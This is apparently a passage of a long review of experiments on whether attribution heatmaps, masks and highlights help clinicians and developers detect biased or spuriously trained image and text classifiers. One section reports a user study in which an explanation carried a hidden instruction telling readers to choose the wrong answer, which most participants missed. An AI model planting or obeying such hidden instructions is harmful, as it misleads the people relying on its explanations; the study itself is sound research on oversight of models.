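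Clinicians often fail to overrule bad advice, even though they can judge the image unaided and their mistakes can be fatal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, since correct ones presumably raised scores too.

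Dermatologists in another study deferred less. According to *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Küper and colleagues found that the 223 participants mostly relied on their own judgement, and relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice.

### Heatmaps that show a model's bias

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest test of whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a bad model's errors. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw up to nine vignettes, which described real patients with acute respiratory failure and included their symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. The first two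 vignettes came without AI predictions, to measure baseline accuracy, and the next six came with them, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

Three of those six predictions came from standard models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

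Chu and colleagues showed their faulty maps beside a sound network's guesses of people's ages. Jabbour and colleagues paired biased predictions with heatmaps that exposed the bias, so the maps gave clinicians good reason to distrust the predictions. In an example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlights the patient's bones, whose density reveals age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told MDedge that the researchers had meant the flaw to be obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

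Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. They recovered an estimated 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but the interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to a recovery of 7.2 points, almost two thirds of the loss. The result is therefore compatible with worthwhile partial protection, but not with full protection. Heatmaps also came with a gain of about 1.5 points for the standard models. Even if both small benefits are real, they are similar in size, so there is little reason to think that clinicians were using the maps to catch the bias in particular.

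Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. A heatmap over the bones should have been a good reason to discount such a diagnosis, but only for someone who knew what a heatmap represents. Jabbour explains the result by saying that a clinician has to understand both the model's explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants were fairly young (median age 34) and worked through an online survey. They were clinicians who treat such patients, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

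### Boxes that point to a finding

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland ran another experiment with 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, looking at each image before seeing advice on it from a supposed AI called ChestAId. The advice was right for six of the images and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions said to support the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

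Three radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the experiment tested ideal displays and not the output of an attribution method.

| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians clearly did better with boxes when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the experiment was too small to show whether boxes helped or hurt, with a rough interval for the difference running from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Physicians with boxes also spent about four seconds less on the advice, and moved towards it faster whether or not it was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. But physicians could also have agreed faster because the boxes showed them where to look, which made verification quicker.

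The results for individual images slightly favour the second interpretation. When the advice was right, the two displays differed most for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed with a box and 46% with a comparison image, and for a hiatus hernia (97% and 80%). For one collapsed lung, 97% of physicians were right with either display. A rib fracture is easy to overlook but easier to recognise once located. The second interpretation doesn't explain why physicians also moved faster towards wrong advice, so both interpretations may be correct.

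Boxes seemed to help radiologists only when the AI's reported confidence was low, and seemed to help other physicians only when it was high. This pattern is hard to interpret because the displays also varied with confidence. The researchers drew tighter boxes and chose more typical comparison images for high-confidence advice.

No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether adding boxes helps more than giving the answer alone. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reported that physicians who are not radiologists benefited from explained advice when the advice was correct.

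In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a study of eye imaging, trainee doctors accepted heatmaps most readily as suggestions. They wanted two or three main points of interest, with a reason for each, rather than a general heatmap. The study recommends letting clinicians look at the image without aid first and making the overlay quick to dismiss.

### Separating the heatmap from the answer

Heatmaps usually come with a model's diagnosis, and many reader studies compare the two together against no assistance. In *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT*, ten readers became better at finding blood clots on brain scans with a model's assistance, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the highlighted region from that of the model's answer. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images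 without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but they might have caught some of the same mistakes just by looking twice.

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They worked unaided, with a model's answer and confidence, or with the answer, the confidence and up to 12 boxes marking the small patches of the image that contributed most to the model's output. The model was a version of BagNet. On a separate set of annotated photographs, 96% of the boxes contained a lesion that an ophthalmologist had marked.

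| | Unaided | Answer | Answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Nearly all of the gain in overall accuracy came from seeing the model's answer. The researchers had selected photographs so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, so ophthalmologists who saw its answer did about as well as someone who always accepted it. Adding the boxes raised accuracy by less than 3 points. The boxes appeared to help most with mild disease, as one would expect, because the lesions are few and tiny and the boxes show where to look. Even there, the 12-point gain over the answer alone was not significant (p = 0.13).

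The time saving, about a quarter, was clearer, although practice may have contributed if everyone did the tasks in the order shown. The boxes did not seem to make readers more vulnerable to the model's mistakes, but the evidence comes from only 15 wrong answers and six readers, three of whom co-wrote the paper. Djoumessi and colleagues also report that boxes significantly improved accuracy when the model was right (p < 0.0001). This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which imply a gain of only about 4 points on those photographs.

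A study of neurosurgeons found even less benefit from a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates it among the few studies with a low risk of bias. The 35 surgeons each read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The map therefore added 0.8 points, with a range of roughly −2 to +4 if the 875 readings in each condition are treated as independent. Some of that gain may be due to repetition, because the conditions came in a fixed sequence.

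Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants a Grad-CAM heatmap before the AI's answer, the reverse of the usual order. The 94 participants, all radiographers or radiography students, looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy was 65.9% unaided, fell to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, and rose to 72.4% after they saw the AI's answer. Averaged over all examinations, the heatmaps barely changed accuracy.

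A heatmap alone doesn't show whether the marked area counted for or against a fracture, and participants who had correctly spotted one may have changed their answer when the map marked a different area. The AI also performed poorly, answering correctly on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The drop is fairly convincing evidence that bad maps can mislead people, although it is based on nine examinations and many participants viewed them on a phone. The later rise is less convincing, because participants judged single images before and after seeing the heatmap but whole examinations after seeing the AI's answer.

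Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, also found poor results with heatmaps. Their 33 physicians and medical students rated heatmaps as slower to use than no explanation, and made more false diagnoses with them than with any other display. But each display came with only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis, so an especially misleading case could have produced this result.

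### How much information the map contains

Clinicians might fail to catch a model's mistakes because they misread the heatmap, or because the heatmap contains no sign of the mistake. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria examined the second possibility without participants. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both networks on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the networks classified up to 12 findings as present or absent, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the site and the network.

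The researchers summarised each map with one number, its *anatomical enrichment*:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's attribution that falls in the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

A map spread evenly over the image has $E = 1$, and one concentrated on the chest has a higher value. If right decisions come with maps concentrated on the chest, $E$ should help to identify the wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the network's confidence, calibrated it on NIH patients, and checked whether adding $E$ improved it. They scored the detector by the area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random right decision above a random wrong one, and is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than guessing.

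At the NIH, confidence alone scored about 0.65 for flagged findings, while $E$ from Grad-CAM scored 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. Adding $E$ to the detector made almost no difference. At every site, the confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011, or about one more correctly ranked pair in 90.

Part of the reason lies in how the convolutional network works. It averages a final grid of features and computes each finding's score $z_c$ from the averages. Grad-CAM for such a network shows the positive part of a map $M_c$ whose values add up to the score itself, apart from a constant $b_c$ and the number of cells in the grid, $H \times W$:

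$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The total amount of evidence in the map therefore adds no information beyond the score. Only the location of the evidence could, and for flagged findings it was a poor guide to whether the finding was real. A confident false alarm requires strong evidence, which is usually in the chest, as it is for a real finding.

For the convolutional network, the relation between $E$ and correctness also changed direction between hospitals. After accounting for confidence, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer errors in Hanoi. Including $E$ therefore made the detector calibrated at the NIH worse in Hanoi, by 0.023. Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. For example, if maps for an enlarged heart are always more concentrated than maps for pneumonia, and heart flags are mostly wrong at one hospital but mostly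 right at another, the relation reverses even though the maps don't help identify which heart flags are wrong. Within single findings, $E$ was close to useless at both sites.

A reader who feels reassured because the heatmap covers the lungs is relying on much the same signal, and training in reading heatmaps would not make it more informative. Rejecting a diagnosis because the map looks wrong can also lead to errors. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that all eight readers first judged benign. The AI called it malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. The paper chose this case as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

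However, $E$ is a very coarse summary. It measures whether attribution falls in the chest, but not whether it falls on the right part of the chest or on anything that looks like disease. The chest region in this study also includes the area between the lungs, so a map that highlighted the spine, as one of Jabbour and colleagues' did, could score well. A radiologist would see at once that the spine is irrelevant to pneumonia. Radiologists can also examine the marked tissue, so a map may help them find information in the X-ray that the map itself doesn't contain. Chapagai and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how well masks direct radiologists to useful parts of an X-ray.

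It could be hard to point accurately with these maps. On a set of Stanford findings, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists marked. The maps were more informative about findings the networks had missed. When Chapagai and colleagues recalibrated the detector with labelled cases from Stanford, adding $E$ improved its detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. Recalibration did not help with false alarms at any hospital.

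## Experiments on recognising a faulty model

A model can give right answers for a bad reason. If most of the arthritis cases in a set of knee X-rays come from one hospital that stamps a tag on its images, a classifier can learn to detect the tag instead of the arthritis. It will do well on test X-rays from the same collection and badly elsewhere. People who check its outputs one by one may find nothing wrong, so they have to judge whether to trust the model as a whole.

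Choosing between classifiers by test accuracy can mean picking the one that generalises worse. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects, because it had learned to rely on authors' names and message headers. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such features, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages.

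Experiments on this task need a sound model as well as a faulty one. Otherwise, a participant who distrusts every model would appear to be good at recognising faulty ones.

### Huskies, wolves and 27 students

The claim that masks expose such faults goes back largely to the husky classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, then showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME masks and answered again.

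Of the 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the masks and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three people who read the answers.

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, and a second look at the ten photographs probably doesn't explain all of it. But no group looked twice without masks, and people who are asked the same questions again with new information may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. *Two4Two* (2021) cites the paper as an example of user studies that lack a baseline. The drop in trust is harder to interpret because the students never saw masks for a sound classifier, and masks might have made them more suspicious of any model.

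The fault was also easy to recognise. Snow explained both visible mistakes, 12 students had thought of it without help, and people with this training know that backgrounds can mislead a classifier.

### A planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included a model that was not faulty. They first checked that masks could reveal a model's reliance on the background. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network on these images. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds, shown without animals, as the animal they had been paired with. For this network, 12 of 15 attribution methods produced masks moderately similar to an ideal mask that marked only the background.

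In the user study, 54 people, most with some machine-learning experience, acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, labels and maps for four breeds at a time, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The faulty classifier was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The table gives average ratings, with medians in brackets.

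| Maps shown | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on planted backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 3.88 (4) | 2.35 (2) |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 (4) | 1.98 (2) |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 (3) | 3.05 (3) |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants were unsure about the faulty classifier and did not reject it outright, which seems too pessimistic for two of the three methods. With SmoothGrad, the average rating fell by 1.8 points on a scale only four points wide, and most participants said one reason was that the map had not highlighted what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one, so those maps apparently did not help them recognise the fault.

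However, every participant saw maps, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed. The researchers tested the faulty classifier on photographs with the planted backgrounds. A participant could notice that every beagle stood in the same canyon and suspect a fault without looking at a map.

Participants judged a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, giving it average ratings of 1.3 with SmoothGrad and 1.9 with Integrated Gradients. They overwhelmingly based these ratings on the visibly wrong labels, not the maps. They would see no such errors from a classifier that relies on backgrounds but still names the breeds correctly.

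### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In these studies, the researchers knew what the fault was, and the pictures made it fairly easy to guess. In practice, a developer may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. The classifiers estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis from X-rays of knees, or recognised ten breeds of dog.

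To confirm that a classifier $f$ really relied on a signal $c$, they took images that it did not assign to the signal's class $j$, added the signal, and counted how often the output changed to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

A classifier counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

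They then compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Each comparison stands for a different situation:

- If the developer suspects the signal, the map for an image that contains it should mark the signal and nothing else. For the tag, SmoothGrad's similarity to this ideal map was 0.66 on hands, 0.49 on knees and 0.76 on dogs. For the blur, no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks.
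- If the developer doesn't suspect the signal and looks only at images without it, the faulty classifier's maps have to look different from a normal classifier's. For the tag classifiers, the similarity between the two was 0.33 to 0.41 with SmoothGrad.
- If a normal classifier receives an image containing the signal, the map should not mark the signal. Maps that do so raise a false alarm.

The poor result for the blur makes sense because a blurred area contains little for a map to highlight. Other signals have no specific location. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a test set where one planted signal is a colour cast over the whole image, and highlighting every pixel would hardly help anyone recognise it.

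Adebayo and colleagues infer from the second comparison that maps do not reveal an unknown tag. This is probably right, but their measurements don't directly support it. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the two classifiers' maps looked rather different. The stronger reason to accept the inference is that a developer normally has only one classifier and cannot make the comparison. Even with two, a difference might mean nothing, since two normal classifiers trained separately could also produce different maps.

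### Doubt without rejection

The same paper reports a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers, again on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's outputs, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, concept activation scores, or the training images that had most influenced an output. Concept activation scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as "tag", that the user defines with example images.

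| Median recommendation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people who had not been warned, and that only concept activation worked for people who had. This conclusion is fair if a method works only when it gets people to reject the classifier. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a company that releases models unless somebody objects would have released this one.

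But the table also contains some evidence in favour of masks. Without a warning, people who saw only the outputs gave both classifiers a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal classifier 4 and the spurious one 3, and the paper marks the spurious classifier's lower rating, compared with outputs alone, as statistically significant. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, as seems to have happened with the influential training images. So the maps raised some doubt about the spurious classifier, though not enough to make people reject it. With SmoothGrad, people who had been warned gave the same median ratings as those who had not, but the difference from outputs alone was not significant.

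Medians are a crude way to report such a result. The median could be 3 whether nearly half of the participants would have refused to use the classifier or none would have. The share who gave a 1 or 2 would be more useful to a company deciding whether to have its developers inspect masks.

Like the participants without a warning, the clinicians who saw heatmaps over patients' bones were looking at an unusual map, but nobody had told them that the model might be biased.

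### False alarms

A mask that marks a hospital tag is good evidence of a fault only if masks don't mark the tag when the model doesn't use it. In the 2022 study, masks mostly marked it anyway. The table shows how closely each method's maps matched an ideal map of the tag. In each pair, the first number is for classifiers that relied on the tag, and the second is for normal classifiers given images with the tag added.

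| | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, SmoothGrad marked the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it (0.73) as when the classifier depended on it (0.76). The gaps were wider on hands, so those maps contained some information. Part of the similarity may come from the rest of the image, since an ideal map of a small tag is mostly blank and so are many real maps.

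Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive values as it passes gradients back through the network, appears to find the tag best. But Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that its maps barely change when someone replaces the weights in the network's later layers with random numbers. A method that depends so little on those layers might mark a tag because tags have sharp edges.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark could not help distinguish them. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their chance of ranking a random dog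 photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph was 92% on similar data, but fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and calculated

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average attribution inside the watermark's area}}{\text{average attribution over the whole image}}$$

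Relative importance was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. For the five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2 to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also picked out the watermark.

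The team also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The photographs looked the same and the networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Someone reading those maps would have reached the opposite conclusion because the images were stored differently.

These results may not generalise far, because the methods included Integrated Gradients but not SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or LIME, and the team tested only one type of network, with default settings. They also discarded the sign of the attributions, which might have shown whether the watermark counted towards "dog". Some of the apparent false alarms may have been accurate. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training did slightly worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark must have affected their outputs.

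Comparing models may still reveal a fault that a single map does not. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined maps from many photographs of people's activities, and found that a less biased classifier gave more weight to the person and generally less to rocks, water and other surroundings. The visual salience of the objects is the same for both classifiers, so it cannot explain the difference.

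### Finding a suspect

False alarms matter less if a developer treats a mask as a suggestion and then checks it. The spurious score is one such check, and a developer can compute it without a mask by adding the tag to some images and seeing whether the outputs change. Once someone suspects the tag, this is better evidence than any map. Masks would then be useful mainly for finding possible problems to check.

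Attribution masks can help people recognise a faulty model only if the image contains the feature the model wrongly relies on. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training photographs. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test photograph because the photograph did not contain it. Tracing the output back to influential training images, and to regions within them, did reveal the patch.

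Other researchers are trying to list the possible spurious attributes automatically. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches a network's internal features for candidates, on the grounds that developers often don't know which attribute to look for. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a similar trend in work with attribution maps. Earlier software sorted the maps into clusters for people to inspect, while newer software tends to locate the shortcuts itself.

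### Choosing between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which of the two newsgroup classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six posts with six highlighted words per classifier, and 100 workers took part in each condition. Most chose the better classifier, especially when software had selected posts that together covered many of the important words. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They could still pick the better classifier because a name or an email header is obviously a poor reason to call a post atheist.

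Im and colleagues set a similar task with images. Two models were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had been trained on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so it actually detected cars. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' outputs and confidence. They then answered 15 questions, mostly about which model was more likely to be right on a given photograph. Participants who weren't shown attribution maps answered 67.8% correctly.

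| | Maps during training only | Maps during training and test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle maps | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of the differences from 67.8% was significant after correction for six comparisons. The drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad came closest to significance (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083). That p-value may be too small, because the published intervals match a calculation that treats all of a person's answers as independent, and each group had only a few people.

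The way participants worked may explain the SmoothGrad results, if they are more than chance. Across the study's two tasks, 39% of people who saw maps only in training mentioned matching a new photograph to similar examples, compared with about 6% of people who also had maps during the test. Some people in the second group described only reading the map. Matching examples is a good strategy here because a few photographs of cars are enough to show which model mistakes them for buses.

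The oracle maps helped people describe the fault. About 42% of those who saw them mentioned that one model responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. But people who saw the oracle maps were not significantly better at choosing the right model for each photograph. A developer who only needs to know that something is wrong with the training labels might still find such a description more useful than a few extra correct answers.

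### Repairing a classifier

The most encouraging results come from asking people to fix a text classifier. In another of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, crowd workers saw LIME highlights for ten posts and marked words that the worse newsgroup classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and passed it to new workers, for three rounds. The process started with 10 workers and produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that the pages existed. Each round took a worker under four minutes on average. Workers largely agreed on which words to delete. About 200 words were deleted, and 174 of them had each been chosen by at least half of the workers.

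Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had people repair neural networks by switching off parts of them. Each network turned a text into 30 features, numbers that respond to particular short phrases, and its last layer weighed them to choose a class. For every feature, workers saw a cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activated it most, and said which class the cloud fitted, if any. If most of the ten workers disagreed with the way the network used a feature, the researchers disabled it:

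$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ is the list of features, $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and constants, and $Q$ contains a column of zeros for each disabled feature and ones elsewhere. The researchers then retrained only the last layer.

On the newsgroup posts, the workers' answers led to about 14 of the 30 features being disabled. The network's F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false positives, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the phrases the network had associated with atheism were the names of people who posted in the group.

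A feasibility study suggests that the workers' judgement mattered, not just the pruning. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the features of a restaurant-review classifier by workers' ratings. Disabling the top third hurt performance considerably, while disabling the bottom third slightly improved it.

These workers had two advantages over the people who inspected image maps. They saw how each feature behaved across the whole training set, so they did not need to come across an input that revealed the fault. They also had to judge every feature, whether or not they already suspected a fault. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses a similar task for image classifiers, in which participants mark concepts that a model should not use. The instructions warn participants about shortcuts and give the example of wolves and snow, so this task also does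 not test whether people would suspect a fault unprompted.

Repairing a model by disabling features can go wrong when a feature mixes good and bad evidence. One network in the *FIND* study learned to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies and relied partly on gender. Disabling about 11 features reduced a measure of the difference in false positives between genders from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. But in a network that detected abusive language, disabling features based on workers' answers increased gender bias. Many of its features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. Workers reasonably judged these features relevant, so the features remained enabled.

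A single annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 out of 30 on average. This reduced nearly all the measures of bias, but it also lowered F1 by 4 points on similar texts and 1 point on a second collection. The annotator could do this only because the researchers already knew which bias they wanted to remove. Larger models would also take much more work. BERT, for example, has 768 features at the equivalent stage.

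## Experiments on how people read and misread highlights

SmoothGrad maps made people doubt a biased classifier but not reject it, and heatmaps over a patient's bones barely changed clinicians' diagnoses. These results show what people decided, but not whether they looked at the mask or how they interpreted it. Other experiments have studied these questions more directly.

### Whether people look

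*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of explanation and found that many participants had hardly looked at them. The 283 people in the analysis predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they studied a table of grades, debts and family background and gave a first answer, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw highlighted table cells, a bar chart or a paragraph showing which facts had mattered.

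In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants missed it. But this test used only paragraphs and bar charts, and only the easiest case, where the AI had just confirmed everyone's correct first answer. It doesn't show how many people ignore highlights, or how many ignore an explanation they have a reason to read.

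When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, paragraphs multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Highlights multiplied them by 1.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so they may have had no effect. Format may not be the only reason for these differences, because the paragraphs and bar charts were tested in a later round with a different AI. The round with highlights used no real model; the researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, then worked out which cells fitted them.

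When people disagreed with the AI, they followed it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

### Reading importance from colour

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how 50 crowd workers judged a word's importance from its colour. Each worker saw 150 short sentences from reviews, with every word shaded in a randomly chosen strength of red, and rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment model.

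The researchers fitted a regression that allows each factor a curved effect. In simplified form,

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots$$

with further terms for differences between people and between sentences. If people read only the colours, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but several other factors also had an effect. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes, and then fell. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones in the same colour, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected people's own views of what matters in a review. One worker rated a red full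 stop only 3 because it was hard to see why punctuation would be important.

The effect of word length is the best established. It appeared again in a study of 25 German speakers who rated words for a fact-checking model and in a study of 60 people who saw real Integrated Gradients values. The effect of sentiment did not reappear in the Integrated Gradients study, and the German study did not test it.

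Some of these effects may not be errors. People rated a word lower when other words in the sentence had stronger colours, which is a sensible way to read a display with no fixed maximum. People also have good reason to doubt a random mask that highlights a full stop as the deciding factor in how a model classified a review.

Schuff and colleagues also tried two corrections. The first used the regression to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words. This removed the upward drift but replaced the original effect of word length with a different, equally distorting one. The second showed importance as bars of equal width above the words, which removed the effect of word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. The study measured only perceived importance, so it is unknown whether either correction would help people predict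 a model's outputs.

### The words on either side

A reader may not treat the two words in "New York" as separate pieces of evidence. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used the same rating task with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random values and 36 who saw SHAP values. The results confirmed the earlier effects of word length and drift.

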